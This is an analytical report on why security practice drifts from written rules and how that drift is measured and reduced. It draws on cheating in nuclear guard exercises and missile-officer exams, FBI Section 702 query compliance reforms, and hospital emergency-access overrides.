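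Dekker argues for the second view. Employees in a labour dispute can bring work to a standstill by following every rule ("working to rule"), which suggests that normal work depends on departures from the rules. Aircraft mechanics may have half an hour to get a plane ready and lack the right part, and their superiors value those who get it ready anyway. Dekker also warns that accident reports, like lists of scandals, leave out the violations that did no harm.

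Staff can fail by adapting a procedure badly or by not adapting it when they should. Dekker's example is an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. The pilots smelled burning and then reported smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel early to make the aircraft light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died.

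A faster descent might not have saved the pilots. But if they had skipped the checklists and crashed while trying to land, investigators could have blamed them for that instead. Dekker argues that stronger pressure to comply makes staff wait for more evidence before they adapt, and that they may not have time to get it in an emergency.

*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) examines such adaptations in a flight squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force. Interviews with 12 of the squadron's 55 staff revealed 33 situations in which its goals conflicted. Staff had developed their own routines for 22 of them. Ten of these routines stayed within the rules. In one, for example, a one-page summary replaced much of the paperwork for requesting a training area. The other 12 broke a rule or guideline, and seven of those were invisible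 outside the squadron.

The researchers judged that 19 of the 22 routines improved productivity. Four made the work slightly riskier and four made it safer. This is encouraging for Dekker, who was one of the researchers, but the ratings rest on what the staff told the team, which had picked a squadron it already thought was good at finding such solutions. The team found evidence of a check for new risks in only one of the 22 cases. Even if the staff were very good at their jobs, they would not necessarily be good at spotting a risk of one in 10,000.

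### When an adversary can learn the habit

This defence of adaptation comes mostly from safety work, where the danger is usually a fire, a mechanical fault or an honest mistake. Unlike these dangers, a thief may study the staff to find out when they skip a check.

A Russian institute switched off its American radiation monitor every Thursday. A thief who picked one of the five working days at random would find the monitor running four times out of five, but one who knew the habit could always avoid it. An average harm rate, such as one in 10,000, can therefore change completely once somebody learns the pattern, and years without a theft don't predict whether one will happen next Thursday.

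Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues expected the squadron's routines to be fairly stable and to pass from one employee to another. A newcomer can therefore learn them easily, even one who plans to steal something, which gives insiders the greatest advantage in exploiting them.

Adapting well also requires feedback, because staff can't learn which security shortcuts are dangerous if they never hear about the ones that failed. A pilot who misjudges a landing finds out immediately, but the CIA didn't learn that its hacking tools had been stolen until about a year later.

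An outsider can also fake circumstances that seem to justify an exception. Suppose someone phones a hospital pretending to be a doctor who has forgotten her password and has a patient in danger. If the story were true, bending the rule might be right, but the employee who answers has only a few minutes to judge whether the story is true.

Strict compliance doesn't solve the problem either, because an adversary can learn the written rule too. The Northern Bank thieves knew which two people they needed. If one of the managers had found an excuse to delay opening the vault, he would have been adapting the procedure as Dekker recommends, though at terrible risk to his family.

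Dekker's case for adaptation therefore applies more narrowly. The squadron's one-page summary changed how staff asked for permission but left the decision with the authorities, so it gave an adversary nothing to exploit. A one-off departure in an emergency is also hard to exploit if colleagues hear about it straight away. An unrecorded habit, such as signing for a colleague at the vault, is much harder to justify because the people who rely on it can't know who else has noticed it.

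## Why do inspections report that rules are followed?

An inspector who visits the vault has to find habits that nobody has recorded, and the staff who know about them have little reason to tell her. Most ways of measuring the gap between rules and practice therefore underestimate it.

### What each method can detect

Suppose she wants to know how often people enter the vault alone. She has six main methods to choose from:

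| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Missing rules, missing signatures, plans that contradict each other | Anything people sign for without doing |
| Announced inspection | Broken equipment, and habits that staff see no reason to hide | Habits that staff know are wrong and can drop for a day |
| Unannounced test | What staff do when they expect no check | Rare violations, unless she repeats the test many times |
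| Audit log | Every use of a badge or account, on every day of the year | Who really used it, and entries that bypass it |
| Direct observation | Workarounds and the circumstances that lead to them | What people avoid doing in front of a stranger |
| Anonymous survey | Habits that leave no trace | What people won't admit even anonymously, and the habits of those who don't reply |

Document review is cheap and doesn't require auditors to enter the secured area, so they may be tempted to rely on it where outsiders have limited access, including at AI developers. But a signed record doesn't prove that the recorded activity took place. At the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found that some guards had signed attendance rosters for refresher training they never received. An auditor who checked only the rosters would have counted those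 guards as trained.

Inspectors can also miss that someone has opened a sealed container, although many people take an unbroken seal as proof that nobody has. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 commonly used types of seal. The researchers could defeat every type without the usual inspection procedures detecting it, in about five minutes on average and with materials from a hardware store.

Announced inspections give staff time to prepare. The Department of Energy's *Protective Force Inspectors Guide* (2005), written for the department's inspectors of guard forces, was also available to the sites they inspected. Sites could use it to find their own faults, but managers could also use it to work out what to tidy up before a visit. Announced inspections can still catch habits that staff consider normal, such as the propped-open door that American auditors photographed in Russia.

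Each method is more useful when combined with another that has a different weakness. If the vault log lists two names for an entry but the door camera shows one person, the inspector has found a violation that neither record would have revealed alone.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the inspector makes 60 unannounced checks at random times and finds two people in the vault every time. If people entered alone 5% of the time, each check would have a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance of 60 clean checks in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. She can therefore rule out rates above about 5% with 95% confidence. She can't rule out 4%, because that rate would produce 60 clean checks about one time in twelve.

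An inspector who finds no violations can use the statistical "rule of three" to estimate how often they could still be happening. If there have been more than 30 checks, all clean, the highest plausible violation rate is three divided by the number of checks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. After 60 clean checks the limit is 5%, which at a vault that staff open 20 times a day would mean one solo entry every day. The inspector would need 300 clean checks to lower the limit to 1%, and 30,000 to lower it to one in 10,000.

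The rule also assumes that the checks are independent. If she makes all 60 in one week, on a day shift with a strict supervisor, she learns very little about the night shift.

A bigger problem arises when staff know the inspector is coming. Suppose 30 of every 100 employees normally break the rule, but 24 of those 30 comply when they expect a check. Only six in 100 will then break the rule during the inspection. If the inspector watches 20 employees, she has about a 29% chance of seeing no violations. If she came without warning, the chance would be less than 0.1%.

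An inspector who finds no violations in sixty checks can put the rate of rule-breaking during inspections below about 5%. But if only one rule-breaker in five keeps breaking the rule during an inspection, the normal rate could be as high as 25%. She can't correct her figures by multiplying them by five, because she doesn't know how many people changed their behaviour. To find out, she would have to compare announced and unannounced visits to the same place.

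### The mock attacks at Y-12

On 26 June 2003, guards at Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge that three protesters broke into in 2012, fought off four mock attacks. Live exercises like these cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so the site relied mainly on computer simulations and used exercises to check some of them. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four. When the guards won all four, the site's federal manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

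The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two guards watched simulations of all four attacks the day before a test in which they were due to take part. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others. The investigators watched the simulations too, concluded that certain events would have shown the guards which attack was under way, and considered the test results tainted.

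They also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s, under several different contractors:

- Managers told guards which building and wall the mock attackers would hit, what they would try to reach, and whether they would create a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards received such details about three weeks ahead, along with the exact number of attackers.
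- A guard followed the mock attackers while they toured the site to prepare.
- Guards parked trucks and other obstacles where they could shoot from behind them.
- Managers replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones, and armed six or seven relief guards who would not normally have been available.
- Guards disabled the laser gear that registered simulated hits. They took out the batteries, put them in backwards, or covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline, so the system could not count them as shot.

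The inspector general called the testimony credible and compelling but found no documents to support or refute it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the guard contractor since January 2000, denied passing on secret details. They said the company trained guards on the site's weakest points, which exercises also targeted, so a guard might wrongly think somebody had tipped him off. This could explain why training sometimes concentrated on the building that the exercise then targeted, but not how guards knew the exact number of attackers.

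Some of the other claims have support from the company's side. One of the two employees accepted that guards had tampered with the laser gear years before, and a Wackenhut official had admitted to the department that standby guards took part in past exercises. Bunn and Sagan present the whole pattern as established, which slightly overstates the evidence for the earlier years.

Wackenhut received $2.2 million in award fees and a rating of "outstanding" for the period through July 2003, according to the Associated Press' *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*. Bunn and Sagan describe the money as bonuses for the exercises, but the Associated Press connects it with the company's overall work. Either way, good results could help the company earn its fee, and Wackenhut also helped plan the exercises its guards took part in.

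Jean Burleson, a senior vice president, said that the two supervisors were standing in for absent colleagues, who had reviewed the same material two weeks earlier. This weakens the case against the two men, but it also suggests that supervisors routinely saw the attacks in advance, which makes the exercise less credible. Burleson also complained that nobody would have objected if the guards had lost as expected. He was probably right, because the manager would have had no reason to ask for an investigation if the cheating had only improved the guards' performance in the two attacks they were not expected to lose so badly.

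Nine years later, another test leaked at Y-12. A month after the protesters' break-in, a team from headquarters arrived to inspect the guards. One evening, an inspector found the next day's knowledge test in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how it got there. The test, with answers, went by encrypted email to a few "trusted agents", people allowed to know about a test in advance. One agent, who worked for the company that ran the plant, forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor. Captains and lieutenants then passed it to the guards who were due to take it.

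Guard supervisors said they had thought the test was a training aid, although its heading identified it as a test. The officer who sent it to the captains had warned that guards should not have the questions "in hand during an audit". He later said he meant only that the questions were need-to-know. The inspector general doubted the supervisors' story but had no direct evidence of an intent to cheat.

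The inspectors had sent the test to the plant's contractor to have the questions checked for accuracy. They said federal officials at nuclear sites often didn't know enough about guard operations to check them.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Launch officers at Malmstrom, the Montana base where a missile crew left the blast door open in 2013, cheated on a monthly written exam that required 90% to pass. The Air Force discovered this by accident, when agents investigating illegal drugs searched officers' phones and found test answers. The investigators admitted that they might not have uncovered the cheating otherwise, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

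By March 2014 the inquiry had implicated 100 officers (U.S. Air Force, *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials*, 2014). The base had roughly 190 launch officers (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Cheating at Malmstrom*, 2014). Lt. Gen. Mike Holmes, who led the main investigation, reviewed 88 of the cases and found evidence of misconduct in 79. Of the 79, 71 had sent or received answers, three had asked for answers without getting any, and five had known about the cheating and not reported it (Breaking Defense, *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*). Messages on the phones suggested that the cheating had gone on from November 2011 to November 2013.

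Lt. Gen. Stephen Wilson, who headed the command responsible for the missiles, said at the briefing that none of these officers had needed the answers to pass. Commanders expected scores of 100%, and some decided promotions by the scores alone. Air Force Global Strike Command reported that when the Air Force retested its whole missile force that January, 97 of the first 100 people passed. This shows that most crew members knew the material, but it is weak evidence about those who cheated, because the Air Force had already removed the 34 officers it then suspected from missile duty.

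Nine leaders lost their posts and the wing commander resigned, though investigators found that none had taken part in the cheating. Their staff thought they knew more than they admitted. The Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* quotes a survey from the investigation in which 60.2% of missile officers agreed to some extent that squadron leaders were aware of improper behaviour. Another 10.4% declined to answer. The survey measured what officers believed about their superiors, who may have known less, but it pointed to a problem that years of exam results had hidden.

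The Air Force said it found no evidence of cheating at its other missile bases. A reporter asked whether Holmes had specifically asked people there if they had cheated. Wilson replied that Holmes had questioned focus groups, and that he himself had asked every crew member for any information that might disqualify them from the job. Few people would volunteer such information. The investigators also found evidence that instructors at the training school, which supplied all three bases, had led students to expect help on tests. Students who went to the other two bases probably received it too, not only those who went to Malmstrom.

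Adam Lowther, who served on the investigation team, thought inspections were partly to blame for the cheating. His *A year later* (2015) describes how staff cuts led to mistakes, which led to tighter inspections, which put more pressure on overworked crews. Many current and former officers told him that this had helped motivate the cheating. They had an interest in blaming the system, but Holmes also found that constant testing and inspection had alienated the crews. When an organisation treats every error as a failure, staff have a reason to hide errors from inspectors.

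The cheating went undetected for so long even though the inspectors were not lenient. In August 2013, while it was still going on, they failed the wing on a nuclear safety and security inspection. The wing's commander called such inspections "as exacting a test as one can possibly imagine" in the 341st Missile Wing Public Affairs' *341st Missile Wing commander issues statement on NSI results* (2013). But the cheating came to light only through a drug investigation.

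### Why warning signs go unreported

Inspectors visit only occasionally, so many organisations require staff to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, with unescorted access to parts of each site. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told some fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. Bunn and Sagan write that apparently none of them reported him, although the rules required it. Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

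In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and superiors for years. The political scientist Amy Zegart studied the case and described it in *Insider Threats*, a panel discussion by the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation. She said that several people had reported Hasan to his superiors, and two had called him a ticking time bomb, but the superiors failed to act.

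Hasan's superiors had several reasons not to discipline or remove him. The procedure for removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and the Army had only 83% of the medical officers it needed. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. Hasan was also about to leave Walter Reed, the hospital where he worked, so they could solve their own problem by waiting. The officer who assigned him to Fort Hood told a colleague there, "You're getting our worst."

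The one investigator who looked into Hasan then drew the wrong conclusion from the Army's records. Promotion reports consisted largely of yes-or-no questions and left almost no room for concerns, and local commanders threw away their more detailed files when someone moved. An FBI-led task force learned that Hasan was emailing a radical cleric in Yemen. The Defense Department official assigned to the case spent four hours searching databases, found only favourable promotion reports, and concluded that the emails were research. He interviewed nobody, though he would probably have learned more from a single conversation with one of Hasan's classmates than from the whole file.

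Bunn and Sagan quote a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, which found that 97% of them had already worried supervisors or colleagues, and that their organisations had ignored the behaviour. The figure covers only people who went on to commit sabotage, so it doesn't show that sabotage is easy to predict. Suppose 300 of an organisation's 10,000 employees worry a colleague in a given year, and one of them is a saboteur. If colleagues reported all 300, 299 of the reports would be false alarms.

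An employee who says nothing about an odd colleague will therefore almost always be right, and will spare that colleague an investigation that could end in the loss of a clearance. People interviewed after an attack may also remember being alarmed by something they barely noticed at the time. The 97% figure supports making reporting easy and its first consequences mild, but it is weak support for treating everyone who worries a colleague as a likely saboteur.

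### What would make a test trustworthy?

The most obvious requirement is that the people who plan a test be independent of the people who take it. After the 2003 exercise, the inspector general asked the Energy Department to consider whether the same contractor should both plan a test and take part in it. But planners also have to understand the site, and in 2012 the federal officials at Y-12 apparently didn't understand it well enough to check a quiz. A department that wants independent tests has to employ people who could do the guards' job, or at least supervise it.

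Other weaknesses are easier to fix. By the time of the 2004 report, Wackenhut had a new procedure that recorded where every guard was at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions, which made it harder to bring in extra guards. Oak Ridge had also bought laser gear in 2000 that could help reconstruct what each participant had done and so expose some kinds of tampering, but nobody had done this for the two exercises the investigators reviewed. Y-12's most useful check was the computer prediction, because it gave the site manager an independent result to compare with the guards' success.

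Incentives also affect inspection results. Malmstrom's exam became pass/fail, and the Air Force later replaced it with an extra monthly session in a launch simulator, where crews could make mistakes without losing their certification. These changes removed the reward for a perfect score. Removing the incentive may be harder with guards, because most guard forces simply don't like to lose, as a security consultant told the Associated Press.

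Live exercises are also too expensive to show how often a guard force would fail. At Y-12's prices, 60 exercises would cost between $3 million and $5.1 million, and even if the guards won all 60, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. It makes more sense to use exercises to look for weaknesses, and to estimate rates from cheap checks that an inspector can repeat hundreds of times, such as whether two people are in the vault.

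At an armed site, a realistic test can also be deadly, because a guard who doesn't know that an intruder is an actor may shoot him. Warning the guard makes the test unrealistic. Bunn and Sagan see no full solution. The inspector general accepted in 2012 that a contractor sometimes has to know about an exercise in advance to keep it safe. One compromise is to tell guards which night an exercise will take place but not where, and to give a few people outside the guard force the power to stop it. The site also has to keep other guards on duty with live ammunition in case of a real attack during the exercise.

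Some useful tests need no mock attackers. A company that made radiation monitors was so confident in its product that it gave a security expert from the Livermore weapons laboratory a radioactive sample to carry through one. He got it through undetected three times out of five.

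## Which measures have brought practice closer to the rule?

To know whether a remedy worked, someone must measure how well people followed the same rule before and after it. Weapons plants and intelligence agencies rarely publish such figures. The FBI is a partial exception, because Justice Department lawyers counted how often its staff improperly searched a store of intercepted messages and kept counting while the FBI changed its procedures.

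### Searching for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the agencies collect Americans' messages too. FBI staff can then search the collection for a particular American by name, phone number or email address.

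*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025) sets out the three tests in the access rule for these searches. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and word the search so that it doesn't pull up much else. An agent who learns that a foreign hacker has been emailing an engineer in Ohio could probably search for the engineer's email address. She couldn't search for the names of everyone who had applied to visit her office just to see what came up.

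From about 2016, lawyers in the department's National Security Division, who review the FBI's searches, found a growing number that failed these tests. Many FBI staff had fundamentally misunderstood the rule. Some were vetting people for damaging information with no specific reason to expect any. Staff often used a tool called a batch job to run many searches at once, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

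In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the FBI's procedures each year, ruled that the way the FBI applied them was inconsistent with the law and the Constitution. The other three agencies with access to the raw data already made staff write down why they were searching it for information about an American, but the FBI did not.

The FBI's first remedy did not fix the problem. From 2019 staff had to give a reason before reading the results, but they could pick one from a drop-down list. In 2020 and 2021 the reviewers still found improper searches for people arrested during protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Batch jobs alone produced tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, a copy of a Wikipedia article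 and a much weaker source than the inspector general, puts the total for late 2020 and early 2021 at more than 278,000.

### What the FBI changed

Until the summer of 2021, a general search of the FBI's systems included the Section 702 data unless the user opted out. The FBI had chosen this setting so that nobody would overlook a threat. As a result, many staff broke the rule without knowing that they were searching the data. The FBI then reversed the default, so users had to opt in.

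It added other measures over the next three years:

| Year (December to November) | Searches for Americans | Reviewed searches that failed the three tests | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | No comparable figure | None |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% | Opt-in default; lawyers approve large batch jobs; staff must write a reason in their own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% | Compulsory yearly training; senior approval for searches about politicians and journalists |
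| 2023 | 57,094 | No comparable figure | Penalties for negligence; staff must write the reason before searching; lawyers approve all batch jobs |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) | A new law leads the FBI to have a lawyer approve every search for an American |

FBI searches of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413, according to an FBI letter obtained by Nextgov/FCW (*FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 2026).

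The inspector general did not try to estimate how much each reform contributed, but the timing rules out two of them as causes of the first and largest improvement. The failure rate had already fallen by two-thirds in 2022, before the FBI introduced penalties or had lawyers approve every search for an American.

The new default probably explains most of the early fall in the number of searches. Searches fell 96% from 2021 to 2022, but one investigation into foreign hackers had inflated the 2021 figure. The fall from 2020 to 2022 was 86%. The surveillance court looked at the first three months after the switch and thought the new default was the only apparent explanation. Lawyers also began approving large batch jobs that June, which may explain some of the fall.

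The FBI's own auditors found a similar improvement. In a sample from the year to March 2021, 82% of searches passed the tests, compared with 96% in a sample from July 2021 to March 2022. These samples included data collected under other parts of the surveillance law, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

In the year after the 2024 law, the National Security Division reviewed 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans. It found that 127 broke some part of the procedures, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Of these, 68 failed the three tests. Typing errors caused 37 of the failures, and in another 13 the user had not narrowed the search properly. The remaining 18 lacked a good enough reason, which was the problem that had originally worried the court.

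The division is independent of the FBI and has a long record of reporting the bureau's failures. But it belongs to the same department as the FBI and works from logs that the FBI supplies. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the division's judgments and did not check individual searches.

Later figures are similar. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that favoured renewing the law, reported that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had put compliance at 98.5%. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives 98.9%. The fact sheet counts only searches that the FBI identified as searches for Americans and the division reviewed, so it omits any that the FBI failed to identify as such.

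### What counts as a search?

The FBI had failed to identify one category of searches. Its main system had a filter that let people reading a foreign target's messages choose a name from a list of everyone in contact with the target and see only that person's messages. The FBI did not regard this as a search, so the system kept no record of it and required no reason or approval, even if the person was American.

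The National Security Division noticed the filter in about August 2024, decided that using it did count as a search, and had the FBI switch it off in early 2025. The FBI later restored a version that records each use and prompts users with the usual questions.

The division thought most uses had probably passed the three tests, because the filter only narrowed the results of an earlier search. But any use that picked out an American had probably broken the rules on approval and record-keeping. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the true number of searches and the true compliance rate for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown.

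This is correct, and it could change the compliance rate a lot. Suppose staff had used the filter to pick out Americans 1,000 times in the year that the division reviewed. With the 127 known violations, that would make 1,127 violations in 10,089 searches, and compliance would fall from 98.6% to about 89%. With 100 uses, it would still be above 97%. The actual number is unknown because the system did not count these uses.

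Just Security also points out that the FBI changed how it counts searches, so comparing old totals with new ones exaggerates the long-term fall. But the figures in the table come from a single government series, and they fall by more than half between 2022 and 2023.

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court signed an opinion on filters that was still secret more than seven months later. According to press reports summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval, reasons and records, and ordered the government to rebuild them. It held that narrowing results to one American's messages amounts to a search of that person. This makes sense because the rule is meant to stop officials from singling out an American without good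 reason, and an official singles her out whether he types her name or picks it from a list.

The Justice Department was reportedly appealing. The government published its 98.9% figure eight days after the ruling and did not mention the court's findings in that month's fact sheets. It also missed a legal deadline of 13 September for releasing the opinion or a summary, and the privacy group EPIC sued for a copy. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the government of breaking the law to hide its misconduct, though that motive is harder to establish than the missed deadline.

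Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension. Collection continued because the court's March order had authorised it until March 2027.

### When a control moves the workaround

Changing the default worked well because it prevented a mistake that staff did not want to make. Staff are more likely to work around a control that hinders something they want to do, as hospital staff did when they put Styrofoam cups over sensors.

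At first, the FBI's system ran a search, hid the results, and showed them once the user had typed a written reason. Reviewers found several cases in which staff had read the hidden messages by other routes without giving a reason. In September 2023 the FBI began requiring the reason before the search, which closed those routes.

Staff could still avoid the question by labelling an American as a foreigner. One employee did this deliberately before the 2023 change. In a later sample of 10,667 searches labelled as for foreigners, the reviewers found that 64 (0.6%) were for Americans. Most of these look like mistakes, since one user following outdated guidance ran 37 of the mislabelled searches the reviewers found that year. There is also no evidence that staff used the filter to avoid approval, and they may not have realised they needed it.

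The strongest technical controls don't depend on what the user says. In 1977 the Air Force took the enable code out of the Minuteman control centres, so a crew could no longer enable its missiles by claiming to have permission. The FBI's system, by contrast, relies on the user's stated purpose. It blocks a search if the user says the only purpose is to find evidence of a crime, a type of search the 2024 law mostly forbids. The National Security Division says the ban has effectively ended improper searches of this kind. But a user who wants such evidence can choose a different purpose from the menu, so reviewers still have to read the written reasons.

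### Emergency overrides

Because a doctor may need a record immediately, many hospitals build an emergency override, or "break the glass" function, into their record systems. It typically works like this:

1. A doctor tries to open the record of an unconscious patient who is not on her list. The system blocks her and displays a warning.
2. She declares that she needs access and gives a reason. Some systems also ask for her password again.
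3. The record opens straight away, often for a limited time.
4. The system marks the entry in the audit log, with her name, the patient's name, the time and the reason.
5. A privacy officer later checks whether she was treating the patient, and asks her about it if this isn't clear.

This is much better than borrowing a colleague's login, because the log records the name of the person who used the system. It could have helped the Israeli interns whose own accounts had too few permissions.

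The last step works only if overrides are rare. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, examined the logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions of this kind. They found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was too big to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons in it were standard phrases or uninformative.

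Suppose a privacy officer can check 50 overrides a day. If staff use 50 a day, she can check them all, and a nurse who looks up her former husband's record will be asked to explain why. If they use 3,000 a day, the nurse has a 98% chance of escaping attention. Staff who see the warning 20 times a shift will also stop reading it. The override then becomes an ordinary way to open a record with an extra click, and the access limit no longer restricts anyone.

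It makes more sense to find out why staff need the override than to tell them to use it less, which would probably send them back to sharing passwords. Røstad and Edsberg thought the more informative reasons in the log could show how to meet those needs without an exception. If half of a hospital's overrides come from doctors covering another ward at night, the hospital can give doctors access to that ward's records while they are on the night roster. There will then be fewer overrides, and they will be easier to check.

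The FBI has an override too, and staff seem to use it sparingly. They can skip prior approval when a search could help prevent death or serious injury. Between March 2022 and May 2025, the FBI recorded 243 approved batch jobs and three emergency ones without prior approval. FBI staff probably face fewer emergencies than doctors, and they know that the National Security Division reviews every batch job. Even so, in the year after the 2024 law, three searches under the exception broke the rules because the users did not write down an adequate reason.

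### Adding approvers and guards

Requiring a lawyer's approval seems to have worked for batch jobs. Since September 2023, when the FBI extended the requirement to all of them, the reviewers have found only two searches within batch jobs that failed the three tests. The number of batch jobs also fell, from about 50 a quarter in 2022 to ten or fewer a quarter from late 2023.

The requirement for a lawyer to approve every search for an American worked less well at first. Staff ran 49 otherwise proper searches without approval in the first year, 23 of them in the first two months. The system prompts staff for the approver's name and the date, but the approval form is separate because the software is too old for the FBI to build the form into it.

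Some searches need two approvals. In one case, an employee correctly wrote on the form that seven searches concerned the news media and needed the deputy director's approval. An FBI lawyer approved the searches without reminding the employee of this, and the employee ran them without asking the deputy director.

It is also hard to tell how carefully the deputy director examines requests, because the FBI keeps no record of refusals. Without one, nobody can tell whether an approver rarely needs to refuse requests or simply approves them all. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, said he had refused several, while another witness remembered two or three. The inspector general recommended that the FBI start recording refusals and suggested that a spreadsheet would do, but the FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy.

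Adding people can also make security worse. Scott Sagan argued this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which describes three ways that hiring more guards at nuclear sites could backfire.

One risk of adding guards is that any new guard might be an insider who helps thieves. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of 100 has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one, and a force of 200 has about an 18% chance. If a single corrupt guard can defeat the site's defences, doubling the force nearly doubles this risk.

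Extra guards may also shirk, because each assumes somebody else will deal with a problem. The FBI lawyer and the employee may each have thought the other would contact the deputy director. Finally, people may take more risks because they feel well protected. A manager who has just hired 50 guards may feel less urgency about repairing the cameras.

Sagan's argument shows that more guards can reduce security, but it doesn't show that they usually do. The effect depends largely on what each guard can do alone. Suppose one guard in 1,000 is corrupt, independently of the others. If a vault opens only when two guards act together, the chance that both members of a random pair are corrupt is one in a million. If every guard can open the vault alone, each new guard adds to the danger. To increase protection, a site should therefore add people whose agreement is necessary, and be much more careful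 about adding people who can open the vault alone.

Since 2024, both the Justice Department's National Security Division and the FBI's internal auditors have reviewed every search labelled as being for an American, and the two share some of their notes. Staff complained of "audit fatigue" from answering to both. The department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that the internal auditors concentrate on areas the division does not cover. This would probably find more problems than reviewing the same searches twice.

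Just Security argues that the FBI should need outside approval, through a warrant or similar court order, before reading an American's messages. It says this is now practical because the number of searches has fallen from hundreds of thousands a year to thousands. An agent with a weak case would have less reason to fear punishment, because the court would only refuse her application. A judge would also be more independent than an FBI lawyer. But a court would probably be slower, and it could not have stopped the filter searches, because the people running them didn't consider them searches and wouldn't have asked for approval.

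### Punishment

In June 2023 the FBI introduced escalating penalties for negligent searches. After a first offence, the employee loses access until they have retrained. After a second within two years, a lawyer must also approve all their searches for at least two weeks. A third leads to a full review of whether they should keep their access.

By November 2024 the FBI had judged more than 800 cases under these procedures. It had found negligence in six and referred one other employee for possible deliberate or reckless misconduct. None of the six had offended again, but six people are too few to show that the penalties worked, especially as most of the cases involved honest mistakes.

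The penalties may have affected people who had done nothing wrong. Witnesses told the inspector general that they had heard colleagues talk about "FISA jail", and some cases took months to settle. The government's fact sheet says anyone involved in a violation immediately loses access while the FBI investigates, but the inspector general had reported a few months earlier that suspension was not automatic and that the FBI sometimes waived it for typing errors. If staff believed suspension was automatic, they had good reason to be nervous.

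Several officials worried that staff were avoiding searches they ought to run. This matters for judging the reform, because avoiding searches reduces violations but may also cause the FBI to miss threats. Nobody has analysed why the number of searches fell, and none of the staff who ran searches told the inspector general that they themselves were reluctant. The new default prevented many unintended searches, but it can't easily explain the 90% fall between 2023 and 2024, because the FBI had introduced it long before. The paperwork, the audits and the penalties may all have contributed.

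Research is mixed on whether punishment deters violations, and the FBI's experience doesn't settle the question. Punishment makes most sense for the rare person who knows the rule and could easily follow it, such as the employee who mislabelled an American to avoid typing a reason.

### Removing rules

Roger Johnston, a physicist who spent years finding weaknesses in security equipment at US national laboratories, has estimated that at least 30% of security rules are pointless or harmful. This is an experienced person's opinion, and nobody appears to have tested it by counting. The true share could be much lower and probably varies a lot between organisations.

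The FBI had at least one rule that fits his description. Staff who wanted to clear marketing emails out of the collection had to search for them first, but these searches broke the rule because they were not meant to find foreign intelligence. In the sample of 10,667 searches, one user's searches for such emails accounted for 43 of the 149 violations. In September 2024 the surveillance court approved an exception for searches made only to find and mark these emails.

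Removing a rule always improves recorded compliance, because nobody can break a rule that no longer exists, so a removal is better judged by whether it causes harm. The exception for marketing emails seems safe because it is narrow and meant to get rid of worthless messages. Dropping the requirement to give a reason for searching would have improved the compliance figures far more, but staff could have gone back to searching for campaign donors.

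### Which remedy for which gap?

For the four kinds of gap, the FBI and hospital cases suggest these remedies:

| Gap between rule and practice | Remedy most likely to help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No rule exists | Write one and make someone responsible for it | Nobody had to approve the FBI's batch jobs until June 2021 |
| A rule exists, but nothing enforces it | Add a technical control or a safer default | FBI staff must now opt in to searching the Section 702 data |
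| Staff work around a control | Make the permitted method easier, then close the other routes | A hospital gives night doctors access to the wards they cover |
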